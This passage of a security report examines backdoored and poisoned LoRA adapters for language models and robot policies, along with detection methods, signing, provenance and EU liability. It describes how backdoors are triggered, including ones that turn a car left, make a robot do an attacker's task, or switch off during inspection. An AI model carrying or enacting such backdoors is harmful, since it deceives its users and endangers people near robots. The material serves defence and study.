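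The 2% rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm among 50 clean adapters. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, which would mean almost 10,000 false alarms for the registry. Lelle's main test produced no false alarms, but it included only four clean adapters, so the false-positive rate could still be up to about 50%. In the test of the second trigger, a clean adapter's gap exceeded the original threshold.

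### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Users could also treat every adapter as suspect and try to suppress any backdoor it contains. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

Their software runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and compares its average internal activity on the two sets. The difference gives a "refusal direction", which is associated with declining harmful requests. The software then repeats this with the adapter attached. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted the direction much more than a clean one did. While the model is answering, the software pushes its activity in the last eight layers back towards the base model's refusal direction, without changing the adapter or base model on disk.

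On Llama-3-8B, this cut the average attack success rate from 77% to 39%, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 72% to 70%. On Mistral-7B, attacks still succeeded half the time. Three existing defences, including further training on clean examples, made almost no difference. Huo and colleagues have made progress, but a backdoor that works two times in five is still dangerous. There is also no obvious reason restoring refusals would stop an adapter from recommending a particular brand.

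Sun and colleagues got a better result with fine-mixing, which blends in the original model's weights and then trains on clean data. In a test on a single adapter for classifying film reviews, it reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Merged adapters, robots and registries

Once someone has merged an adapter into its base model, a weight detector has no separate A and B to examine. A user who has the exact base model could subtract it to recover the correction, but this is less reliable if the publisher has compressed the merged model or merged in several adapters. Behavioural probes still work, because they use only the model's answers.

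None of these studies tested a robot policy. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose detector was over 99% accurate on adapters for an image classifier and for a model that answers questions about pictures. In both cases, the detector had trained on the same kind of backdoor it was tested on.

It is unclear whether any registry runs a detector of this kind. Hugging Face does not list one among the Hub's scans, but a registry could run one without announcing it. Lelle argues that such tools can be built now and should be standard practice on large hubs.

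Calibrating Lelle's weight detector for a registry as varied as the Hub would take a lot of work, because publishers there choose many different ranks and each rank would need its own threshold. Behavioural probes avoid that work, but the registry would have to run every adapter on its base model and choose suitable test questions for each task.

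## What changes when the adapter moves a robot?

When an adapter controls a robot, its errors become movements that can break things or injure people. Besides its base model, a robot adapter depends on a few numbers in a separate file that determine how far the robot moves for a given output. If those numbers are wrong, a good adapter can become dangerous even without an attacker.

### From training to motor commands

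Suppose a student wants a small tabletop arm to put cups on a shelf. She records many demonstrations by guiding the arm through the task, then uses LeRobot to train a LoRA adapter for SmolVLA. SmolVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

In Hugging Face's example, the rank r and α are both 64, so α/r is 1 and the software adds the correction BA without scaling it. The training command also specifies the Hub repository for the finished policy.

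By default, the adapter changes two types of attention matrix in SmolVLA's "expert", the part that produces actions. It also changes the layers that carry joint readings and actions into and out of the model, because these probably depend on the task. The parts that process the images and the instruction stay frozen. She can choose other layers, or train some of them in full.

LeRobot policies also come with two processors. Hugging Face's *Processors* describes these as the layer that transforms data between a robot, a dataset and a policy. When the student's arm is running, the software repeats these steps many times a minute:

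1. It reads the cameras and the arm's joint positions.
2. The preprocessor scales the readings, using statistics from the training data, and converts the instruction into tokens.
3. The base model and the adapter calculate an action in scaled numbers.
4. The postprocessor converts those numbers back into the robot's own units.
5. A further processor can change the format or apply limits specific to the set-up.
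6. The software sends the result to the motors.

The processor files are small. Hugging Face's *policy_postprocessor*, from a published policy with six-value actions, is 691 bytes long and points to a separate safetensors file for the statistics. The matching *policy_preprocessor* has a setting for renaming inputs, so a mistake there could swap two cameras.

### How wrong scaling makes a good policy unsafe

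In the student's recordings, the shoulder joint had an average position of 20° and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8°. When the policy outputs 0.25 for that joint, the postprocessor calculates:

target = average + output × standard deviation = 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 22°

Now suppose she loads statistics from a different dataset, in which the arm swung much more widely. The average is still 20°, but the standard deviation is 40°.

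| | Correct statistics | Wrong statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's output | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target position | 22° | 30° |
| Movement from 20° | 2° | 10° |
| Speed needed at 20 commands a second | 40° per second | 200° per second |

The software has no reason to report an error. The file has the right shape and 40 is a perfectly valid number.

The joint readings may not reveal the mistake either. If the preprocessor uses the same wrong statistics, it converts the new position of 30° to (30 − 20)/40 = 0.25. With the correct statistics, a position of 22° would have given (22 − 20)/8, which is also 0.25. The policy therefore receives the same joint reading as if the arm had correctly moved to 22°, and only the cameras could show that the arm is in the wrong place.

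Mixing up units would be worse. If the postprocessor output 22 degrees and the motor software read the number as radians, the target would be three and a half full turns.

A user can end up with the wrong statistics in several ways. Hugging Face has moved the statistics from the model weights to the processor files, and provides a script for converting older models. The user's program can also supply statistics from a dataset when it creates the processors, and can load processors from a Hub repository or a local folder. This makes it easy to combine an adapter with someone else's processors.

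Normalization statistics are sometimes hard to find. In Hugging Face's *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user who wanted to run the policy π0.5 outside LeRobot found both processor files but not the averages and standard deviations.

An attacker could change the statistics without changing the adapter's weights or checksum, and a malware scanner would find only a few ordinary numbers. This risk is inferred from how the files work, not from a known attack.

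### Backdoors that make a robot fail

Researchers have also put backdoors in the robot policies themselves, as others have in language models. *BadVLA* (2025) used a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. The attack first trained the part of the model that processes images, so that the trigger produced a very different internal representation. It then froze that part and trained the rest on clean data, so the rest never learned to handle that representation. When the trigger appeared, the arm started normally but gradually strayed from its intended path.

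In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the model completed 93% to 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The average attack success rate was 96% to 98%, depending on the trigger. *BadVLA* did not test the attack on a real robot.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the arm's starting pose as the trigger because an object such as a mug can be hard to recognise in different light or from another angle. They slightly changed the starting pose in 10% of the training examples and reversed every movement in those examples. On a real SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, the attack made five kinds of policy fail 90% to 98% of the time. Without the trigger, SmolVLA's success rate at picking up a block fell only from 91% to 88%.

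Someone has to put the arm in the trigger pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do it. Poisoned recordings are enough to plant the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to publish an adapter. If the student downloaded a dataset of such recordings to add to her own, she might train the backdoor into her adapter herself.

*SilentDrift* (2026) exploits the short sequences of actions that many policies plan at once. One of its two targets, VLA-Adapter, is a complete policy despite its name.

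### Backdoors that give a robot another task

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, reran earlier attacks and found that one of them, BadVLA, still made three models fail nearly every simulated task. They then built BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot do the attacker's task instead of the user's. It needs both a trigger object in view and the word "magic" in the instruction.

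Li and colleagues trained this backdoor with LoRA, usually at rank 32. Both the backdoor and the ordinary skill improved as the rank rose from 4 to 32. The robot completed the attacker's task 58% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time on a real Franka arm. Without the triggers, the real arm completed its ordinary task 60% of the time. In one test, the arm put a piece of fried chicken on a plate when told to throw it away.

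The real-robot tests matter because simulation can overstate an attack's success rate. TabVLA, an earlier attack that forces the gripper open, worked 94% of the time in simulation with a visual trigger on the same model, but only 20% on the real arm.

Huang, Chen and colleagues got similar results with far less poisoned data in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026). For each real task, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. They trained one LoRA adapter on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, then fused both into the model, so a user would receive an ordinary full model.

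In the tests on a real arm, the attacker's trigger was an extra blue cup, which the robot was meant to put on a plate instead of doing its assigned task. The robot did this in 46 of 80 trials, and the assigned task failed in 72 of the 80. Without the cup, the robot completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean model. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task 78% of the time on average.

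### A clean adapter on a backdoored base model

The student's adapter could be clean and still inherit a backdoor from its base model. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked for the parts of a VLA model that change least when users train it further. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle joint readings and actions. The researchers put a backdoor triggered by a blue mug in only the stable parts, then trained the model further on clean data as a user would.

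The attack still succeeded 95% of the time afterwards on simulated LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, a widely used open model. LeRobot's default LoRA settings leave SmolVLA's image and language parts completely frozen, so a backdoor there would probably survive too, although nobody in this study tested SmolVLA.

Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 80% on a real Franka arm. This rate measures the relative drop in task success when the trigger, a mug, is present, and the robot wasn't very good even without it. In one task, the robot succeeded in putting an object in a box 18% of the time without the mug and 2% with it, which counts as an attack success rate of 89%.

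*BadVLA* reported that its backdoor kept average success rates of 91% to 98% after further training on clean data for other tasks, but Zhou and colleagues measured 32% on OpenVLA. The dispute isn't settled, because Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and the two studies used different training procedures. Huang and colleagues' backdoor lasted fairly well. After 5,000 steps of clean training, its success rate in one simulated test fell from 86% to 73%, while the model's ordinary success rate fell from 95% to 90%.

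### A poisoned adapter that drives a ROS 2 car

The test closest to a malicious download used a language model instead of a VLA model. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, connected four language models to a small robot car through ROS 2. Each model turned a written request into a structured command with a speed, turning rate and duration, which another node sent to the motors.

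The attack started from the assumption that someone had installed a LoRA adapter without knowing it was poisoned. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", so "Move the car forward" worked normally, but "Move the robot car forward" produced a command to turn left by about 90°. The attack worked 83% of the time on average in simulated and real tests, and the robot followed ordinary requests more than 93% of the time.

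An earlier version of the attack failed. It taught the model to write "Turn left" in plain language, but when the software then prompted it for the structured command, the model usually followed the user's original request. The attacker therefore has to know the command format, which is not hard to learn when the robot's software is public.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis then added a second language model to check whether each command matched the request. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20% but raised the delay from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. If a "stop" command had to pass the same check, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel at least 4 metres before it stopped.

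The table compares the main studies. "Failure" means that the attack only had to stop the robot from completing its task.

| Study | What the attacker trained | Attacker's goal | Attack success | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Parts of the model, in two stages | Failure | 96–98% (simulation) | 93–100% (simulation) |
| Guo and colleagues | Policies, on poisoned data | Failure | 43–90% (simulation), 90–98% (real) | 79–97% (real) |
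| Li and colleagues | Model, with LoRA | Another task | 58% (simulation), 50% (real) | 60% (real) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selected parts of the base model | Failure | 86–95% (simulation), 80% (real) | 28% (real) |
| Huang and colleagues | Two LoRA adapters, fused into the model | Another task | 78% (simulation), 58% (real) | 60% (real) |
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis | LoRA adapter for a language model | A left turn | 83% (simulation and real) | Over 93% (simulation and real) |

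### Detecting a backdoor while the robot runs

A robot's owner could also monitor the policy as it works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that visual triggers tend to affect a model through a small, compact part of the image. Its software checks for unusual uncertainty inside the model and covers the suspicious area, which reduced attack success without retraining. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector meant to work on new tasks as well. It learns only from trusted runs without triggers, so its user does not need to know what the trigger looks like.

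*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) presents backdoors that activate only on a combination of robot state, image and instruction. Another instruction can suppress them even while the physical triggers are present, so an inspector who happened to use it would see the robot behave normally. The attack evaded all three defences tested on OpenVLA.

### Stolen credentials in ROS 2

A software package can take control of a robot without changing its policy. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, November 2025) demonstrated this on a QCar2, a small autonomous research vehicle. The car used a camera to drive a route with four stop signs.

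The researchers had turned on ROS 2's security features, which encrypt messages and require each node to prove its identity with a certificate. At first, these protections prevented an attacker's computer on the same network from even listing the car's protected topics.

To begin the attack, the researchers modified a copy of the ROS 2 security tools and packaged it for installation on Ubuntu. In their scenario, the package came from a malicious third-party distributor, not from the official ROS repository. The tools worked as usual, but when the owner used them to create the car's credentials, the tools also sent copies of the credentials to the attacker, disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The car had no general internet access, so the attacker needed a computer on the same private network to receive the copies.

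With the stolen keys, the attacker's computer joined the system as a trusted participant. Encryption no longer helped, because the false messages had valid credentials and the other nodes accepted them. The attacker sent 60 messages a second, enough to drown out the real ones. Sakib and colleagues tried five kinds of false message, one at a time:

- A throttle value of zero made the car brake and stay still on a clear road.
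- A throttle value of one made it accelerate suddenly and crash at high speed.
- False steering values made it turn abruptly and leave its route.
- A report that a stop sign was 0.6 metres away made it stop too early.
- A report that a nearby stop sign was 5 metres away made it drive past without stopping.

These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often each attack would succeed. The researchers also did not test whether such a package could get through the official ROS review. But that review doesn't look for malicious code, and a driver from a third-party repository could steal keys in the same way if it had access to them.

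### A flaw in LeRobot's policy server

LeRobot can run a policy on a separate, more powerful computer. The robot sends its observations over the network to a policy server, which sends actions back. CVE-2026-25874, a vulnerability record published in April 2026, describes a serious flaw in this arrangement. According to NIST, the US standards agency that publishes the National Vulnerability Database, LeRobot used pickle to read these messages and neither encrypted the connection nor checked who was at the other end.

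Anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a malicious pickle and run code on it without a password. The flaw was extremely severe because an intruder could also take over the robot's own computer, which controls the motors.

The flaw is in the serving software. A clean safetensors adapter would not have protected the student, because the dangerous pickle arrives in a network message. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1, and LeRobot's latest stable version is 0.6.1. Users should update and keep the policy server on a network that strangers cannot reach.

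### What physical limits prevent

Owners can limit a robot's speed, force and working area whatever the policy outputs. These limits work best when the motor controller or a separate safety device enforces them independently. LeRobot has a place for limits after the postprocessor, where one could catch the student's scaling mistake. But an intruder who exploited the policy server's flaw to run code on the robot's computer could remove that limit.

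A speed limit makes collisions less violent, because an arm moving at a quarter of the speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. A limit of 60° per second would also slow the student's arm from the 200° per second caused by the wrong statistics, but the arm would still go to 30° instead of 22°.

If moving 30° would take the arm into a wall or a person's seat, a workspace limit could stop it first. A force limit helps if the arm still hits something, but it offers less protection when the arm is holding a knife or a cup of hot coffee.

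An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem and reaching the button. That might take a second, in which a joint moving at 200° per second could turn more than half a circle. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if an arm without brakes loses power and drops a heavy load.

Much of the harm in these studies would stay within such limits. The poisoned language model's command to turn left was identical to a normal one. BackdoorVLA needed no more speed or force to put the discarded chicken on a plate than to perform the correct action. A similar backdoor in a pharmacy could make a robot put the wrong medicine in a tray while moving gently and staying in its permitted area. TabVLA only had to make the gripper open, which every gripper must be able to do.

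Sakib and colleagues recommend that nodes reject messages with physically implausible values. This could stop some false commands, but it would miss a false stop-sign distance of 0.6 or 5 metres, because a real sign can be that far away. A better check would compare readings over time. The false report kept the sign 5 metres away while the car drove towards it, and software that also had the car's speed could detect that this was impossible.

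### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

No one seems to have publicly reported a malicious robot adapter outside research. The backdoors and credential theft described here were all research demonstrations.

A real case might be hard to recognise, though. Language models usually answer fluently, so a strange reply stands out, but robots often fail. In Zhou and colleagues' real-world tests, even the clean policy failed about seven times in ten. If a backdoor made such a robot drop a cup whenever a blue mug was on the table, its owner would probably blame the lighting, the camera or the training data.

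## What would justify trusting an adapter?

A user has good reason to trust an adapter after confirming who made it, pinning the exact file versions, loading the files without running untrusted code, and testing them on the system that will use them. None of these controls is enough alone, and even together they could miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The user therefore also has to limit what the model or robot can do and be ready to roll back the adapter.

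### Fixing the files

A user can pin an adapter by specifying a commit or by recording a hash (a checksum such as SHA-256) of each file. A commit identifier covers the whole repository at one moment, while a file hash covers a single file but also works for copies from other sites. A version name such as "latest" does not pin an adapter, because the publisher can point it to new files.

Pinning an adapter shows that its files are the same ones the user examined earlier, but not that those files were good. The user also has to pin the base model, the chat template and the loading software, since a change in any of them can alter the result.

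### Controlling who can publish

Publishers on the Hub can sign their commits with the program GPG. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key made the commit. Someone who steals only the publisher's access token cannot forge a signature but can still upload unsigned commits, so signatures help only users who notice when one is missing.

Many publishers upload from an automated job on GitHub or a similar service, and until recently they had to store a Hub token there. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced an alternative in June. If the lawyer with the contract adapter sets up a "trusted publisher", it works like this:

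1. She tells the Hub which GitHub repository, branch and workflow (a file of automated steps) may publish her adapter.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed, short-lived statement of where it is running.
3. The Hub compares the statement with her settings and issues a token only if they match exactly.
4. The job uploads the adapter with that token.

The token lasts an hour and can write to only one repository, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, while an ordinary token works until someone revokes it. The lawyer should therefore revoke her old tokens too.

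PyPI has a similar feature, and its *Security model* warns that a weakness in the workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential. An attacker who altered the lawyer's training script on GitHub could publish a malicious adapter through a genuine process.

### How signing works

A publisher can also sign the files themselves, so that the signature remains useful when someone copies them to another registry. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works with any file format, so publishers can use it for adapters:

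1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature separately, leaving the original files unchanged.
4. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key.
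5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an identity provider and gets a temporary key, so they have no long-term key to lose. The user has to specify which identity and provider they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

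The user must learn the signer's expected identity from somewhere other than the adapter's page. The fake Privacy Filter could have had a valid signature from Open-OSS, with instructions on its page to check for that name.

If an attacker trains a backdoor into an adapter and then signs it, the manifest contains the hash of the backdoored file. The user's software calculates the same hash, and every check passes, because nobody has changed the file since the attacker signed it. The same happens when an honest publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data.

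Signing can protect easily overlooked files if the publisher includes them in the manifest. Verification would then fail if someone changed an adapter's scaling constant or a robot's normalization statistics.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle have adopted the standard. Nobody seems to have published what share of models or adapters are signed. Red Hat exaggerates when it writes that nobody signs safetensors files.

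### Tracing a file to its source

A build service can sign a record of the source code it used. The security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) calls this record build provenance. A robot maker could require every copy of acme_gripper_driver to come from Acme's own source repository and an approved build service. At SLSA's level 2 and above, an attacker cannot forge the record, so a substitute built elsewhere would fail the check. But an attacker can publish acme_griper_driver, with one "p", and give it valid provenance from the attacker's own repository.

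A provenance record for a weight adapter could identify its training script, data and base model. That would help investigators, but an accurate record does not make an adapter trained on poisoned data safe. Repeating the training to check the record would usually produce slightly different weights.

Compiled software is easier to check. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets an identical binary. If independent groups reproduced the ROS gripper driver, an intruder on the build farm could not alter the binary unnoticed. After the 2019 key exposure, the ROS team could have used reproducible builds to compare its old packages with newly built ones. ROS does not seem to publish such comparisons, and they would not reveal malicious code already in the source.

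### Limiting what a bad adapter can do

Users can set their software to load only safetensors files and to refuse remote code. They can also download the files first, then load them in an isolated environment with no network connection, credentials or private data. Isolation leaves any malicious code with little to steal and no way to send it out, but it does not show that the adapter is safe.

The same principle applies after testing. If the drug researchers' assistant in Red Hat's demonstration had been able to email only colleagues, the backdoored adapter could not have emailed their work to an outsider. The email system would enforce that limit whatever triggered the backdoor, so nobody would have to find it first.

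An internal mirror with an approved list stops staff from bypassing these checks. SLSA recommends waiting before accepting new versions of open-source packages. A one-week delay would probably have kept out the five models with altered chat templates, which Hugging Face removed within days. It probably would not have kept out the fake Qwen and DeepSeek repositories or the nullifAI models, which stayed up longer. Urgent security fixes need a way around the delay.

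### Testing the exact combination

Testers should use the base model, adapters, adapter strengths, chat template and tools that will run in production. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs, so approving each adapter separately leaves many combinations untested.

If an adapter fails on a fraction p of inputs of some kind, the chance that it passes n random tests of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 tests, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate on those inputs is below 1%, but it does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger was not among the tests. Backdoor detectors can help, mainly with the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find.

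The table compares the controls. "Partly" means that a control helps in some cases or only limits the damage.

| Threat | Pinned files | Signature from a known publisher | Build provenance | Safetensors and isolation | Approved internal mirror | Testing the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | No | Yes | Yes, if the true source is known | Partly | Partly | No |
| Changed version | Yes | Partly: the publisher may sign a bad update | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly, if repeated |
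| Code execution | No | No | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Weight backdoor | No | No | Partly: may identify bad data | Partly: may prevent leaks | No | Partly |
| Bad combination | Partly: preserves a tested one | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Registry breach | Yes, if pinned before the breach | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | Yes, if the builder is elsewhere | Partly | Yes, for earlier copies | Partly |

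### A LoRA for customer service

An online shop runs a customer-service model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and finds a LoRA on the Hub advertised as handling returns better. The shop should first consider training its own. Training a LoRA can be quick and cheap, so a shop with good records of past conversations may not need a stranger's file.

If the shop still wants the public adapter, it could proceed as follows:

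1. An engineer follows a link from the publisher's own website, downloads one commit to an isolated computer and verifies the signature if there is one. She keeps only the safetensors file and the configuration.
2. She checks that the configuration names the expected base model and that the matrix shapes fit. She records hashes of the adapter, configuration, base model and chat template.
3. She attaches the adapter to the shop's own copy of the base model and compares answers to 300 ordinary questions with and without it.
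4. She tries to provoke bad behaviour with invented customer records, pasted emails and requests that should not use any tool. She examines the model's tool calls as well as its replies.
5. The shop copies the files to its private registry, and the server loads them at start-up. The refund system lets the model refund only the logged-in customer's orders, and a person must approve anything over €50.
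6. For the first week, the adapter handles 1% of conversations, and staff review every refund.

The shop treats an update as a new adapter and repeats every step. It rolls back by restarting the server with the previous set of files. If staff suspect a backdoor, they should also check the tool logs and replace any credentials the model could reach, because removing the adapter will not recover leaked data.

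The shop should refuse the adapter if it requires a setup script, remote code or pickle weights, or if nobody can identify its publisher outside the Hub. A missing signature is a weaker reason to refuse, since many honest publishers may never have signed anything. The shop should also refuse the adapter if it makes an unexplained attempt to send out an invented customer record, even if this happens only once in 1,000 tests, because a backdoor with a rare trigger would produce that result.

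### A policy and a driver for a robot arm

The student's laboratory wants to install acme_gripper_driver and a published LoRA adapter for SmolVLA that puts cups on a shelf. It has to check both, and then check that they work together:

1. The lab installs the driver from the official ROS repository, saves a copy of the package and stops automatic updates. Someone reads the code in the release repository, looking especially for anything that downloads files.
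2. The lab disconnects the robot's computer from the internet and prevents the driver from reading other nodes' security keys.
3. The student pins the adapter, base model, processors and normalization statistics as one set.
4. She compares the statistics with the arm's physical range. For the shoulder's average of 20° and standard deviation of 8°, three standard deviations either side give −4° to 44°. The wrong value of 40° would give −100° to 140°. If the joint can only move between −90° and 90°, something is clearly wrong.
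5. With the motors off, she feeds recorded observations to the policy and compares its actions with those in the recordings, including their units.
6. She runs the arm slowly, with independent physical limits and nobody within reach. She varies the starting pose, the objects on the table and the wording of the instruction, because researchers have used all of these as triggers.

The lab should update the driver and the policy separately and repeat the last two steps each time. A new driver that expected radians instead of degrees could make an unchanged policy dangerous.

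To roll back, the lab stops the arm, restores the saved driver and policy files, and repeats the slow test. It needs its own copy of the driver because the main ROS repository may no longer offer the old version. If the driver might have been malicious, the lab must also replace its ROS 2 security keys, since an attacker could keep using stolen keys after the driver is removed.

The lab should refuse the policy if its statistics are missing or do not fit the arm, or if it fails whenever an irrelevant object, such as a mug, is in view. It should also refuse the policy if it often fails without such an object, partly because frequent failures make it hard to test for backdoors. The lab should refuse the driver if it needs internet access or other nodes' keys without a good reason.

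### Legal responsibility in the European Union

In the European Union, responsibility falls mainly on whoever sells the finished product. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected hardware. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

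The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it does not cover a student who publishes a free, open-source adapter as a hobby. It probably does cover Acme's free driver, because the driver helps Acme sell grippers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July guidance, explains that free software can count as commercial if it helps the supplier make money from other products.

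Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it commercially, so the Hub and ROS do not become responsible for a stranger's package just by offering it. But an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may be a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them under the Act. The Open Source Robotics Foundation may be a steward of ROS. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for not exempting organisations that provide only incidental support.

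A manufacturer that builds a free component into its product must exercise due diligence, for example by checking for known vulnerabilities and running security tests. It must also fix vulnerabilities in the whole product and report them to the component's maintainer.

The online shop may fall outside the Act because, as Orrick notes, the rules usually exclude software that customers use only remotely. But if the shop supplies an app that needs the model for one of its functions, the model could count as part of the app.

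It is unclear whether a weight adapter by itself counts as software under the Act, which defines software as "computer code", because the adapter contains only numbers. Gating could also matter because, according to Orrick, software does not qualify as open source if its code is available only on restricted terms. The Act also treats some demands for personal data as a sign of commercial activity, so a publisher who collected email addresses for marketing might lose the exemption. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out.

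For robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a robot with digital elements will have to comply with both that act and the Machinery Regulation. A 2026 amendment removed much of the overlap between the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

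Someone who adds an adapter to another manufacturer's product can become its legal manufacturer. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this happens when a company substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others. The Machinery Regulation also places a manufacturer's obligations on anyone who substantially modifies a machine, according to Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023).

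According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a risk serious enough to need new protective measures. A policy that stacks a different kind of cup would probably not be a substantial modification, but one that swings the arm into a walkway might be if the lab has to build a fence. The lab could then have a manufacturer's obligations even if it never sold the arm.

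### Should registries be stricter?

Requiring approval before listing would stop some attacks that now reach users. If the Hub had automatically refused any upload described as a LoRA adapter but not in safetensors format, it would have blocked test-lora-weights, the fake adapter that stole information from people's computers. This rule would affect few honest publishers, though researchers who use unusual formats would need a way to request an exception.

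Human approval would cost far more because the Hub receives so many models, and a student might wait weeks to share an experiment. Automatically rejecting adapters with suspected backdoors in their weights would also block many harmless ones.

Verifying publishers' identities would make it harder for banned attackers to return under new names, as they often do. It would also exclude researchers who need to remain anonymous, and the stored identity documents would attract thieves. Verification makes more sense for accounts that claim to represent a company, since they have less need for anonymity and more power to mislead.

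Mandatory signing would be fairly easy with Sigstore, but attackers could sign their files too. Sigstore's public service also records signers' identities in a permanent log, often including an email address. Requiring signatures would exclude older adapters whose publishers no longer maintain them, so a registry would do better to encourage signatures and display the signer's identity clearly.

Asking ROS's volunteer reviewers to read every driver's code would delay releases and might lead some reviewers to quit. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the European Commission create voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, and manufacturers and public authorities could help fund these programmes. Under such a programme, companies that sell robots could pay for reviews of the drivers they depend on.

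A sensible compromise would let anyone publish but require more checks before a registry promotes an upload. For example, the Hub could make new repositories wait a few days and pass a manual check before they appear on its trending list, which the fake Privacy Filter topped within a day. Honest publishers would lose very little, and reviewers would have a few dozen popular uploads to examine instead of thousands.
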